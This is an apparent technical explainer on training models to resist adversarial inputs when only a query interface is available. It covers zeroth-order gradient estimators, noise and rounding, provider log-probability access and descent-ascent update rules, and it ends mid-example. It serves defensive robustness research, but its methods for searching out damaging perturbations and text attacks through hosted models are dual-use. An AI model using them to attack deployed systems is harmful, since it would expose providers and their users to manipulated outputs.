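# Gradient-free minimax training for adversarial robustness through a query interface

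## What a query interface lets an outsider see and train

Gradient-free minimax training trains a machine-learning model to withstand deliberately altered inputs when the trainer can see only the model's answers. It combines adversarial training, in which a defender trains on the most damaging inputs an attacker could construct, with zeroth-order optimisation, which improves a function by comparing its values at chosen points, without computing derivatives. Ordinary adversarial training uses derivatives at every step, and computing them requires access to the model's internal weights. Many models now run on their owner's servers, where a customer can do little more than send an input and receive an answer. Each such exchange is called a query.

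### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an ordinary input plus a small change that makes the model get it wrong. *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes changes that fool a well-trained classifier but are too slight for a person to notice. The attacker works within a perturbation budget ρ, the largest change allowed. One budget in the paper's experiments is 64/255, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, with each colour value running from 0 to 1. The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour images with 3,072 values each. Spreading that budget evenly would change every value by little more than one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

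Write x for whatever the defender trains, y for the attacker's change to the input, and f(x, y) for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Adversarial training is then a minimax problem:

min over x of max over y of f(x, y), with ‖y‖ ≤ ρ.

The inner maximum is the worst-case loss g(x), the highest loss an attacker can cause for a given x. The defender looks for an x that makes g small. With many training examples, each example gets its own y, and f is the average loss.

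For a linear classifier, g has an exact formula. Suppose the classifier multiplies the input a by weights x, the correct label c is +1 or −1, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−c x·(a + y))). The attacker's best choice is y = −cρx/‖x‖, which lowers the margin c x·a by ρ‖x‖. If the margin is 2, the weights have length 3 and ρ is 0.5, the margin falls to 0.5 and the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.47. Deep networks have no such formula, so the defender has to search for the worst y.

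A defender who has the weights starts with a small or zero change y to the input, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and moves y a short way along it, since that direction raises the loss fastest. If y exceeds the budget, the defender projects it, meaning replaces it with the nearest change that fits. After several rounds, the defender holds y fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights x, and moves x a short way against it. The process then repeats with new examples. Zhang and colleagues credit this method to Madry and colleagues (2018) and count it among the most effective defences known.

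*Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) traces the justification for the weight step to Danskin's theorem, from 1966. If y is the worst change for the current x, then moving x against the gradient of f with respect to x also lowers g. This is no longer guaranteed if the defender stops the inner search before finding the worst change.

The procedure needs two gradients, one with respect to the input and one with respect to the weights. Software computes both by working backwards through the network's layers, but a query interface doesn't provide either one.

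### Smoothness, concavity and stationarity

Proofs that a minimax method converges depend on assumptions about the shape of f. The definitions here follow *Zeroth-Order Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Problems with Improved Complexities* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020).

The loss is *smooth* with constant ℓ if its gradient changes by at most ℓ times the distance moved:

‖∇f(x₁, y₁) − ∇f(x₂, y₂)‖ ≤ ℓ · ‖(x₁, y₁) − (x₂, y₂)‖.

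A function is smooth if its slope can change but never jumps. Smoothness matters more than usual without gradients, because an outsider estimates the slope at one point from the function's value at another and needs the slope to stay nearly the same between them.

The loss is *strongly concave* in y with constant τ if, for every fixed x, it curves downward everywhere by at least τ. This means that f(x, y₂) lies at least (τ/2)‖y₂ − y₁‖² below the tangent at y₁. The loss then has a single peak, like a dome, so an attacker who keeps climbing reaches the top from any starting point. If there were two peaks, the attacker might stop at the lower one and report too small a worst case.

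The *condition number* κ is the ratio ℓ/τ. A perfectly round dome has κ = 1, and a long narrow ridge has a large κ. The climber must take steps short enough for the steep sides, so it moves slowly along the gentle spine. On a simple quadratic ridge with κ = 100, a climber with step size 1/ℓ covers 1% of the remaining distance along the spine at each step and needs about 230 steps to cut that distance to a tenth.

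A point is *ε-stationary* if the gradient of g there has length at most ε. Wang and colleagues state this as an average over the method's random choices, E‖∇g(x)‖² ≤ ε². The function is nearly flat at such a point, but the point may be a minimum, a saddle point or even a maximum, so ε-stationarity doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss is low. They settle for it because g is usually nonconvex in x, and finding the lowest point of a nonconvex function is usually infeasible.

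Wang and colleagues also define stationarity for the pair (x, y), requiring the gradients with respect to x and y to both be small. But an attacker who uses the whole budget generally stops at its edge, where the loss is still rising and the gradient with respect to y is far from zero. Liu and colleagues measure convergence by how far a projected step would move each player, divided by the step size. This measure suits adversarial training better because it is zero at a maximum on the edge of the budget.

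### What someone without the weights can train

Owners may keep a model closed because, as Zhang and colleagues mention, attacks can recover training data from a disclosed model. They add that retraining is expensive where many separate models would need it, as in medical imaging. An outsider can query the model but cannot change its weights, so even a perfect gradient with respect to those weights would be useless. The outsider also could not estimate that gradient, because doing so would require running the model with slightly different weights.

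The defender's variable x must then be something the outsider controls or the provider agrees to change. Liu and colleagues distinguish a one-sided black box, in which only the minimising player lacks gradients, from a two-sided black box, in which both players lack them. The term one-sided also fits the reverse case, common in practice, in which only the maximising player, here the attacker, lacks gradients. Liu and colleagues designed their method for attackers, however. In their evasion example, the minimising player is an attacker who crafts one perturbation to fool several black-box classifiers at once.

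| What the defender trains | Who lacks gradients | d_x, values the defender trains | d_y, values the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end before a fixed model | Both, but only for the fixed model's part | All weights of the front end | One input: 3,072 for CIFAR-10 |
| Pattern added to every input | Both | Up to the size of one input | One input |
| Text prompt | Both | Tokens in the prompt, each a discrete choice | Tokens the attacker writes |
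| Fine-tuning job at the provider | Attacker | Weights the provider adjusts, often undisclosed | Tokens or pixels in each attack |
| The provider's own model | Attacker, if limited to queries | All weights, commonly billions | Tokens or pixels in each attack |

A front end is a component the defender owns and places before the fixed model to clean its inputs. Zhang and colleagues use a denoiser, which they train against random noise rather than an attacker that searches for perturbations. The defender can differentiate the front end in the ordinary way, so it only has to estimate the fixed model's gradient with respect to the front end's output. For CIFAR-10, that gradient has 3,072 values, however many weights the front end has. By the chain rule, the attacker needs the same gradient. If the defender and attacker both update from the same point, they can estimate it from one batch of queries.

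Larger pictures make the estimate much harder. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has 150,528 values. Liu and colleagues note that SciPy's version of COBYLA, a standard gradient-free solver, accepts at most 65,536 variables, too few for a single ImageNet picture.

An added pattern is a simpler defence, a fixed set of values that the defender adds to every input before sending it. It has no internal structure to differentiate, so d_x is the number of values in the pattern. A text prompt has few parts, but they can't be changed in small steps. A 50-token prompt, for example, might draw each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 separate options. The defender can swap tokens and compare losses, but the bounds of Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues assume continuous variables. Prompts made of continuous vectors avoid the problem, but a text interface does not accept them.

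In a fine-tuning job, the customer uploads examples and the provider computes the weight updates. The customer can search for attacks by querying the model, pair each attack with the correct answer and request another round of training, so the descent steps are few and large. OpenAI stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027.

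The provider has the gradients for its own model but may still choose to generate attacks through queries, because text attacks are discrete and a deployed system often includes filters or tools that gradients cannot be computed through. Attacks found through the public interface also show the provider what an outsider could find.

The outsider can also build a copy of the model and train on the copy's gradients. Zhang and colleagues object that this requires knowing what kind of model to copy, and that reconstructing a model from its outputs takes very many queries, even for recognising handwritten digits.

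### Turning an answer into a loss

Every method in this field needs f(x, y) as a single number. How good that number is depends on what the interface returns.

The best case for an outsider is an interface that returns full probabilities. If the model gives the correct answer c a probability p, the loss is −log p, which responds to every small change in the input. A common alternative is the margin, the log-probability of the most probable wrong answer minus that of the correct one. The margin is convenient for attacks because it is positive exactly when the model errs.

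Language-model interfaces have at best returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position. If the correct token is on this list, the loss is −log p as before. If it is missing, the outsider learns only a lower bound on the loss. Suppose the list has five entries and the lowest has probability 0.01. The loss on the correct token is then at least 4.6, but it might be 5 or 15. The bound also moves when the fifth entry's probability changes, even if the correct token's probability stays the same. Practitioners can reduce the problem by wording the task so that a few single-token answers, such as "yes" and "no", receive nearly all the probability.

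If the interface returns only a label, the loss is 0 when the label is right and 1 when it is wrong. This loss is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the boundary between labels, so comparing two nearby inputs nearly always gives no information. One remedy is to add random noise to the input many times and use the share of wrong answers as the loss. That share varies smoothly but takes many queries to measure. Near 50%, estimating the difference between two shares with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 5,000 queries for each share. Another remedy is to fix a direction and measure how far the input can move before the label changes. Halving the search interval ten times locates the boundary to within a thousandth of the interval's original length. The distance to the boundary is continuous, and an attacker can try to shorten it.

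An outsider needs a way to score sampled text, such as an exact-match test, a second model acting as judge, or a classifier for harmful content. The loss is the average score over repeated samples. In Wang and colleagues' notation, this is the stochastic problem f(x, y) = E[F(x, y, ξ)], where ξ is the random draw behind each answer. They assume that individual scores are unbiased estimates of the loss and that the gradient noise has bounded variance.

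The estimators of Liu and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues also rely on a less obvious assumption, which causes more trouble. They subtract two losses measured under the same ξ, so that much of the noise cancels. A defender can reuse the same training example for both measurements, but usually cannot make a hosted model repeat its random sampling. The noise from that sampling then stays in the difference, and dividing by the smoothing step μ, the distance between the two inputs, magnifies it. With a standard error of 0.05 in each averaged score and μ = 0.01, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 7, which would obscure most slopes worth measuring.

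### What providers return in late 2026

The largest providers have tended to return less over time. Google added log-probabilities to its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud service, in July 2025, giving developers scores for the chosen token and its leading alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). But in the developer-forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user posted an error message rejecting requests for log-probabilities from the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews, which had accepted them until that day. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, found the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned the values. The reply on Google's forum was that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is "working as intended".

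Whether OpenAI allows requests for log-probabilities depends on the model and its reasoning effort setting. The 3 September 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* rules out log-probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, along with custom values for temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability parameters from any request whose reasoning effort is other than "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so the documentation does not rule out log-probabilities for them. However, a defender who uses "none" measures the model's loss when it answers without intermediate reasoning, and a defence tuned to that loss may not work as well for customers who leave reasoning on.

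Interfaces have not always behaved as documented, so a practitioner should test the exact request before planning around it. Users in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* ran the same requests against several models. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token but failed with a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 worked with twenty alternatives but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. An interface that scores only the chosen token is a poor source of losses, because it doesn't return the probability of the right answer when the model answers wrongly.

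Older models exposed more log-probabilities. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that a request for the top twenty from GPT-4.1 nano worked. But OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, three months after giving notice.

General-purpose models now do much of this work for pictures too, through the same interfaces. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept images as well as text, so a defender who probes them with altered pictures faces the same limits on what they return. OpenAI also sells something close to a label interface. Its Decisions API, generally available with GPT-6 Luna since 22 October 2026, turns text and images into typed answers and accepts up to 400 questions per request. It may be the most practical option for a defender who needs many labels and little else.

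Since June 2026, OpenAI has also let developers request moderation scores for the input and output in the same response. When log-probabilities are unavailable, these scores provide a graded signal instead of just a verdict. But they come from a separate moderation model, so a defender who trains on them learns to lower that model's estimate of harm, which may differ from the actual harm.

Prices vary enough between models to determine which experiments are affordable. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 and $10. A million queries of 1,000 input tokens each cost about $100 on Luna and $2,000 on either Sol model, before output. For input that GPT-6 Sol has recently processed and stored, OpenAI charges $0.20 per million tokens. This discount applies to the opening text that a request shares with an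 earlier one, so an attacker who varies only the end of a long prompt pays much less than a defender who keeps rewriting the instructions at the top.

Providers can limit how fast a customer sends queries, separately from how much the customer spends. OpenAI sorts customers into three usage tiers, Build, Launch and Grow, by how much credit they have bought, and sets monthly usage limits by tier and rate limits by model. Traffic that rises too quickly can trigger an error even when the customer has money left, so a program that sends thousands of queries needs to increase its rate gradually. Google has at times set a separate cap on log-probability requests. A user in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached a daily maximum after three calls to an older Gemini model.

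OpenAI's safeguards and access rules limit testing. OpenAI monitors agent work by GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment and may stop a conversation for review. It also blocks some requests on safety grounds, which leaves the training program without values for those inputs. These gaps will cluster around the most harmful inputs, where the defender most needs measurements. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Rosalind, a biology model, only to approved organisations for internal research, and limits its Daybreak security programme to approved defenders working on explicitly authorised engagements.

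The function being queried can also change during training. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The models' losses on the same images may have changed even though their names did not. OpenAI also regularly updates the model behind its "chat-latest" label. A defender who estimates slopes from small differences should send both queries in each comparison close together, and should periodically query a fixed set of reference inputs to detect changes in the model.

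## Estimating gradients from returned values

An outsider estimates a slope by subtracting the losses at two nearby inputs and dividing by μ, the distance between them. Estimators differ in the directions they probe and in how they combine the results. The formulas below estimate the attacker's gradient for a fixed x, with f(x, y) shortened to f(y). The same formulas estimate the defender's gradient when y is fixed and x varies.

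### One value at a time

The coordinate-wise estimator changes a single input value per query. If e_i is the direction that changes only value i, the forward difference is

ĝ_i = [f(y + μe_i) − f(y)] / μ.

All d entries, one per input value, share the query at y, so a full estimate costs d + 1 queries, or 3,073 for CIFAR-10. The central difference steps both ways and costs 2d queries, or 6,144:

ĝ_i = [f(y + μe_i) − f(y − μe_i)] / 2μ.

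The extra queries in a central difference make the estimate more accurate. On a curved loss, a forward difference can differ from the true slope by up to ℓμ/2. In a central difference, the errors from curvature on the two sides cancel, leaving an error of at most Mμ²/6, where M bounds how fast the curvature changes. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) derive both bounds in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* and show that the error of the whole gradient is at most √d times the bound for a single slope. If the returned values are exact, halving μ halves the first bound and quarters the second.

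### Random directions

A random-direction estimator measures the slope along q random directions, multiplies each direction by its slope and averages. If the directions u₁, …, u_q are uniform on the unit sphere, the forward version is

ĝ = (d/q) Σ [f(y + μu_i) − f(y)] / μ · u_i.

The factor d is needed because one unit direction captures, on average, only 1/d of the gradient. The Gaussian form draws every entry of u_i from a standard normal distribution and drops the factor d, since those vectors have length about √d. Either form requires q + 1 queries with forward differences and 2q with central ones, and q can be as small as 1.

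The symbol μ means different things in the two forms. A unit-sphere probe moves the input by exactly μ, while a Gaussian probe moves it by about μ√d, or 55μ for CIFAR-10. Anyone who copies μ from one form to the other needs to convert it.

Subtracting f(y) reduces the variance of the gradient estimate but doesn't change its average over directions. Without the subtraction, each term contains the whole loss divided by μ, and Berahas and colleagues note that the variance then grows without bound as μ shrinks.

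Averaged over all directions, these estimators return the gradient of a smoothed version of f rather than of f itself. For the unit-sphere form used by Liu and colleagues, the smoothed function f_μ at y is the average of f over a ball of radius μ around y. For the Gaussian form used by Wang and colleagues, the average is weighted by a Gaussian centered at y. For example, if f(y) = y³, averaging over the interval from y − μ to y + μ gives y³ + μ²y, whose slope at zero is μ², while the slope of f there is zero. Sampling more directions does not remove this error, which shrinks only when μ does.

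For a smooth loss, Berahas and colleagues bound this bias by ℓμ for the unit sphere and √d·ℓμ for Gaussian directions. The two bounds agree once μ is converted to distance moved. *From Cursed to Competitive* (Farzin, Braun and Shames, 2026) uses a looser but also common Gaussian bound, (μ/2)ℓ(d + 3)^(3/2). At d = 3,072, this is about 1,500 times larger than √d·ℓμ.

Loose bounds lead to impractical settings. Wang and colleagues' guarantee for simple descent-ascent requires μ of order ε·d^(−3/2)·κ^(−2). With ε = 0.1, κ = 10 and d = 3,072, that is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, ignoring the constant. If the gradient has length 1, a probe of this size typically changes the loss by about 6 billionths, but 32-bit numbers near 1 are at least 60 billionths apart, so most differences would come back as zero.

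Ma and Huang (2025) remove the bias altogether in *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization*. They start with a difference at a fixed step and add a correction from two smaller steps, chosen at random from a shrinking sequence. They divide the correction by the probability of choosing it, so that the estimate equals the exact slope on average. The basic version needs four queries per direction, and variants with two or three still have finite variance. The proofs assume exact answers, and Ma and Huang warn that small steps amplify noise. If each answer carries independent noise of a fixed size, the variance is infinite, because the random draw sometimes picks a step so small that the noise dominates the estimate. The method is therefore poorly suited to a hosted model that samples its answers.

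### Why random directions waste most queries

In high dimension, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given gradient. For a gradient of length 1 and 3,072 input values, the typical slope along a random direction is 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. The query measures only that small component of the gradient. When the estimator multiplies the direction by the slope and by d, the resulting movement is mostly perpendicular to the gradient. Averaging cancels this perpendicular movement only slowly.

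The error is easiest to see on a linear loss, which has no curvature, so μ does not matter. The last column of the table gives the mean squared error as a multiple of the gradient's squared length.

| Estimator | Forward queries | Central queries | Error on a linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coordinates | d + 1 | 2d | 0 |
| q Gaussian directions | q + 1 | 2q | (d + 1)/q |
| q unit-sphere directions | q + 1 | 2q | (d − 1)/q |
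| q orthogonal random directions, q ≤ d | q + 1 | 2q | (d − q)/q |

Berahas and colleagues derive the Gaussian value. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization*, show that d − 1 is the minimum for a single random direction if the estimate must be unbiased as μ shrinks. Fixed-length directions achieve this minimum, including unit-sphere directions, vectors of random plus and minus signs, and randomly chosen coordinates. Gaussian directions give a slightly higher value because their lengths vary. The difference is trivial at d = 3,072, though fixed lengths also make extreme estimates less likely.

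For a general smooth loss, the variance is still of order d/q. Liu and colleagues' bound has a second term, 2η²/b, where η bounds the gradient's length and b is the number of training examples in the batch. Using more directions does not reduce this term, so a defender with a small batch can use many queries to estimate an accurate gradient for unrepresentative examples.

With q = 192 directions for a CIFAR-10 image, the mean squared error is 16 times the gradient's squared length, so the typical error is four times as long as the gradient. The estimate points about 76 degrees away from the true direction. A step along it still raises the loss on average, but most of the movement is perpendicular to the gradient. Zhang and colleagues trained their denoiser with this many directions and measured certified accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly with a guarantee that no change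 within a given radius alters the result. At radius 0.5 it was 5.06%, compared with 30.22% with true gradients. Ordinary accuracy was 44.81%, compared with 71.80%.

Getting the typical error down to half the gradient's length takes about 12,300 unit-sphere directions, four times as many as measuring every coordinate takes. Simulations by Berahas and colleagues on a linear function of 32 variables are consistent with this. One Gaussian direction never brought the error below the gradient's length in 10,000 trials, and 128 directions brought it below half that length about half the time. Berahas and colleagues also prove that the number of directions must grow in proportion to d for a fixed relative accuracy, and conclude that random directions offer no advantage over finite differences in standard optimisation methods.

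Random directions remain useful when the budget is well below d queries per step, because many rough steps can still make progress. However, using fewer queries per step means taking more steps. Berahas and colleagues point out that with two queries per step, the step size must be about d times smaller. Farzin and colleagues prove that gradient-free methods can need no more iterations than ordinary ones on strongly convex problems, but each iteration averages enough directions to control the variance, and that number can still depend on d. Wang and colleagues set the number of directions to q = 2(d + 6), which is 6,156 for a CIFAR-10 image and leaves a typical error of about 0.7 times the gradient's length.

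### Noise and the choice of μ

Suppose each answer carries independent random noise with standard deviation σ. The difference of two answers has noise √2σ, and dividing by μ turns this into √2σ/μ. Adding the worst-case curvature error gives a total error along one direction of about

ℓμ/2 + √2σ/μ.

The first term grows with μ and the second shrinks. The sum is smallest when they are equal, at μ = √(2√2σ/ℓ).

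With σ = 0.0001 and ℓ = 10, the best μ is about 0.005 and the error bound is about 0.05. For a gradient of length 1, the typical slope along a random direction is 0.018, so the error in a single measurement can be about three times the slope being measured.

Averaging over random directions removes much of this error. The noise is independent from one answer to the next, so its effect shrinks as q grows. Curvature adds the same error to the measured slopes along u and −u. The estimator multiplies that error by opposite vectors, so it cancels on average and leaves only extra scatter. With the numbers above, noise raises the number of directions needed for a typical error of half the gradient's length from 12,300 to about 39,000. Curvature would raise this number to about 66,000 if it equalled ℓ in every direction. But ℓ describes the most sharply curved direction, and most others usually curve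 much less, so a μ several times larger than the formula gives is worth trying.

The coordinate estimator has no scatter from random directions, but its curvature errors do not cancel over repeated measurements because it always steps the same way along each coordinate. Noise in the shared query at y shifts all d entries by the same amount. Repeating that query a few dozen times and averaging the results nearly halves the noise variance of the whole estimate, with about 1% more queries.

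Central differences help most when answers are noisy, because they allow a larger μ. Their error along one direction is about Mμ²/6 + σ/(√2μ). For σ = 0.0001 and M = 100, the best μ is about 0.013 and the error is about 0.008, less than half the typical slope. In this example, doubling the queries cuts the error bound to less than a sixth. The advantage shrinks if the curvature changes quickly, and at M = 1,000 the error rises to about 0.018.

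In practice σ is easy to estimate by sending the same input repeatedly, but ℓ is unknown. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, avoid estimating it. They assume that no answer is wrong by more than Δ and compute, along one direction,

r = |f(y + 4μu) − 4f(y + μu) + 3f(y)| / 8Δ.

The weights cancel the loss's value and slope, leaving only curvature and noise. If r is below 1.5, noise dominates and μ is too small. If r is above 6, curvature dominates and μ is too large. The search multiplies or divides μ by four until it has found one value that is too small and one that is too large, then tries their midpoint.

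For example, suppose Δ = 0.0001 and the curvature along u is 10. The search starts at μ = 0.0115, where r is about 10, which is too high. It then tries μ = 0.0029, where r is about 0.6, which is too low. The midpoint, μ = 0.0072, gives r = 3.9 and passes the test. The best μ for this worst-case noise is 0.0063. If the outsider keeps the earlier answers, each change in μ by a factor of four needs only one new query. Running the test along several random directions also shows whether typical curvature is far below the worst case.

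### Rounded answers and rounded inputs

Repeating a query returns the same rounded value, so averaging repeated queries does not reduce rounding error as it does random noise. Berahas and colleagues' analysis still covers rounding, because they assume only that each answer is within a known distance Δ of the true value. The forward-difference error along one direction is then at most ℓμ/2 + 2Δ/μ, and this bound is smallest at μ = 2√(Δ/ℓ).

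If an interface rounds probabilities to two decimals and the loss is one minus the correct answer's probability, Δ is 0.005. For ℓ = 10, the best μ is about 0.045 and the error bound is about 0.45, or 25 times the typical slope of 0.018. If the true probability is 0.7312, the interface reports 0.73. A probe of length 0.045 changes the probability by about 0.0008, so the interface still reports 0.73 and the estimated slope is zero. If the true probability is 0.7346, a probe that raises it changes the reported value to 0.74, and the estimated slope has magnitude 0.22, about twelve times too large. Changing the probability by 0.01 along a typical random direction takes a step of about 0.55, more than twice the perturbation budget of 64/255.

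Taking logarithms magnifies the rounding error in small probabilities. A probability reported as 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, so the loss −log p lies between 3.7 and 4.2. A reported 0.00 gives an infinite loss.

Rounding can also affect inputs, because many image formats store colour values only at levels 1/255 apart. A random probe of length 0.005 changes each of 3,072 values by about 0.00009, far less than half a level, so saving the image in such a format restores the original. Changing every value by one level uses nearly the whole budget. If only one value changes by one level, the step is 0.004, close to the best μ in the earlier noise example. For ordinary image uploads, small steps are therefore often possible only along directions that change one or a few values.

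### Getting more from each query

Once μ is reasonable, the simplest way to reduce variance is to add directions. Doubling q halves the variance and doubles the number of queries, but reduces the typical error by only 29%.

*A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (Rando, Traoré and colleagues, 2025) uses random directions that are mutually perpendicular, which avoids measuring nearly the same slope twice. The table shows that this reduces the error by a larger fraction as q approaches d. At q = 192 and d = 3,072, the mean squared error falls only from 16 to 15 times the gradient's squared length, because random directions in so large a space are already nearly perpendicular. At q = 1,536 it falls from 2 to 1, and at q = d it reaches zero. As Berahas and colleagues explain, someone who has already queried d unstructured directions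 can get the same benefit by solving a system of linear equations for the gradient instead of averaging, although noise can make the solution unstable if some directions are nearly parallel.

Rando and colleagues combine these directions with an occasional full gradient estimate, which covers every coordinate for every training example. Between full estimates, they use a few directions and examples to estimate how the gradient has changed since the last one, and add that change to the stored gradient. Each full estimate takes about 3.1 million queries for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their analysis covers only minimisation. In a minimax problem, the opponent's variables change too, so the stored gradient goes out of date sooner.

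Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025) reuse past queries more directly in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*. They keep the losses returned over the last N steps and include them all in each new estimate. They also subtract the average of the stored losses instead of f(y), which saves a query and lowers the variance. In attacks on a network that reads handwritten digits, the full method cut the average number of iterations to success from 6,530 to 1,100 under one update rule and from 2,330 to 856 under another. The averaged baseline alone reduced these averages to 3,260 and 1,240. Reusing losses biases the estimate, because it then approximates the average gradient over the last N points. Qiu and colleagues' bound on this bias grows with the step size, so reuse suits small steps. In adversarial training, a short history for each player is safer because old losses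 were measured against an opponent that has since changed.

Reducing the dimension can save the most queries. If the attacker changes each 4 by 4 block of pixels uniformly, separately for red, green and blue, a 32 by 32 image has 192 adjustable values, and the attacker can measure all of their slopes with 193 queries. The estimate misses any part of the gradient that varies within a block. A random 192-dimensional space would capture only a sixteenth of the gradient's squared length, no better than 192 orthogonal directions. Reducing the dimension therefore helps only if the chosen space contains most of the gradient. Zhang and colleagues find a suitable space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them.

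An earlier estimate can also guide the choice of directions. In their work on minimum variance, Ma and Huang show that directions along which the slope has a fixed size do as well as directions of fixed length, and are more accurate for the gradient's largest entries, which suits gradients concentrated in a few entries. Choosing such directions exactly would require knowing the gradient, so Ma and Huang use an estimate instead, and a poor estimate reduces the benefit.

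### Checking an estimate

A practitioner can check most of this before a long training run, starting with how many differences are exactly zero. If a large share are zero, rounding is hiding the effect of the probes, and either μ should be larger or the probes should concentrate on fewer input values.

The next step is to compute two estimates at the same point with separate random directions and measure the cosine of the angle between them. If each has cosine c with the gradient it targets, their cosine with each other is about c² on average. For 192 directions on a CIFAR-10 image, exact answers should give about 0.06. Unrelated vectors of the same dimension typically give about 0.018, positive or negative, so it takes several pairs to tell the difference. The noise in the earlier example lowers the expected value to 0.019, about the size that unrelated vectors typically give by chance.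 Agreement does not rule out bias, because both estimates use the same μ.

Bias can be checked by halving μ and repeating the measurements along the same directions. New directions would change the estimate by themselves and hide the effect. If curvature was the main source of error, the measured slopes shift by a consistent amount, and a second halving shifts them about half as much with forward differences or a quarter as much with central ones. If noise was the main source, the slopes scatter about twice as widely after each halving. A usable μ is small enough to avoid the first pattern and large enough to avoid the second. There may be no such μ if the loss has kinks or jumps, and it has jumps when the interface returns only labels.

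The most direct check is to measure the slope along the estimate with fresh queries. For a gradient of length 1 and 192 directions, the slope should be about 0.24 with exact answers and 0.14 with the noise above, compared with 0.018 along a random direction. A central difference measures it with only two queries. If the slope is near zero or negative in several trials, the estimate is not worth following. Running the same code on a local model whose gradients are available also helps, after adding the interface's rounding and noise to the local model's answers. The practitioner can then compare the estimate with the true gradient and choose μ and q without querying the interface.

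## Running gradient descent-ascent on estimated gradients

In gradient descent-ascent, the defender repeatedly updates x to lower the loss while the attacker updates the perturbation y to raise it. When both use estimated gradients, every update requires new queries. The attacker also has to update y quickly enough to track the worst perturbation, which changes whenever x does.

### Three update rules

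Write ∇̂ for an estimated gradient, α for the defender's step size and β for the attacker's. ZO-Min-Max, the method of Liu and colleagues, alternates between the players. The defender moves first and the attacker responds to the new x:

x_new = proj[x − α ∇̂ₓf(x, y)]

y_new = proj[y + β ∇̂ᵧf(x_new, y)]

Here "proj" is the projection onto the allowed set.

Wang and colleagues propose two other methods. In ZO-GDA, the defender and attacker both move from the same point, so the attacker responds to the old x. In ZO-GDMSA, short for gradient descent with multi-step ascent, the attacker takes K steps while x stays fixed, and then the defender takes one step. Each round starts from the previous round's final y.

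All three guarantees assume the loss is smooth with constant ℓ and strongly concave in y with constant τ, but it may be nonconvex in x. The table gives the settings the proofs use. For ZO-Min-Max, the table simplifies Liu and colleagues' conditions by using ℓ for both smoothness constants and assuming ℓ is well above 1.

| Setting | ZO-Min-Max | ZO-GDA | ZO-GDMSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's step α | At most about 1/(72κ³ℓ) | 1/(82,944 κ²(κ+1)²(ℓ+1)) | 1/(12(κ+1)ℓ) |
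| Attacker's step β | Below τ/(12ℓ²+8) | 1/(6ℓ) | 1/(6ℓ) |
| Ascent steps per round | 1 | 1 | Order κ log(1/ε) |
| Directions per estimate | Free choice of q | 2(d+6), with each player's own d | 2(d+6), with each player's own d |
| Smoothing step μ | At most 1/(d√T) over T rounds | Order εd^(−3/2)κ^(−2) | Order εd_x^(−3/2) for x, κ^(−1/2)εd_y^(−3/2) for y |
| Allowed sets | Bounded and convex for both players | x free; y may be free too | x free; bounded and convex for y |

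In every column, the defender takes much shorter steps than the attacker. At κ = 10, the attacker's step is about 600 times as long as the defender's in ZO-Min-Max, at least 167 million times as long in ZO-GDA, and 22 times as long in ZO-GDMSA.

None of the guarantees covers the method's final x. Wang and colleagues prove that at least one of the points visited is ε-stationary but do not identify which one, and Liu and colleagues' bound applies to a round picked at random. A defender should therefore save several candidates during training, attack each with fresh queries and keep the one with the lowest worst-case loss.

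### A small problem by hand

Suppose the loss is f(x, y) = 2xy − y², where the defender controls x and the attacker controls y. For a fixed x, the loss peaks at y = x, so the worst-case loss is g(x) = x² and the defender should end at x = 0. The true slopes are 2y in x and 2x − 2y in y. A forward difference with μ = 0.01 gives the exact slope in x because the loss is linear in x. In y, curvature lowers the estimate to 2x − 2y − 0.01.

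The example starts at (1, 0) with α = 0.1 and β = 0.25. In ZO-Min-Max the defender goes first and finds that f(1, 0) and f(1.01, 0) are both 0, so x stays at 1. The attacker then finds f(1, 0.01) = 0.0199, which gives an estimated slope of 1.99 instead of the exact 2, and moves to y = 0.25 × 1.99 = 0.4975. In the second round the defender measures a slope of 0.995 and moves to x = 0.9005, and the attacker moves to y = 0.6965. The table compares the three methods, with K = 3 ascent steps for ZO-GDMSA.

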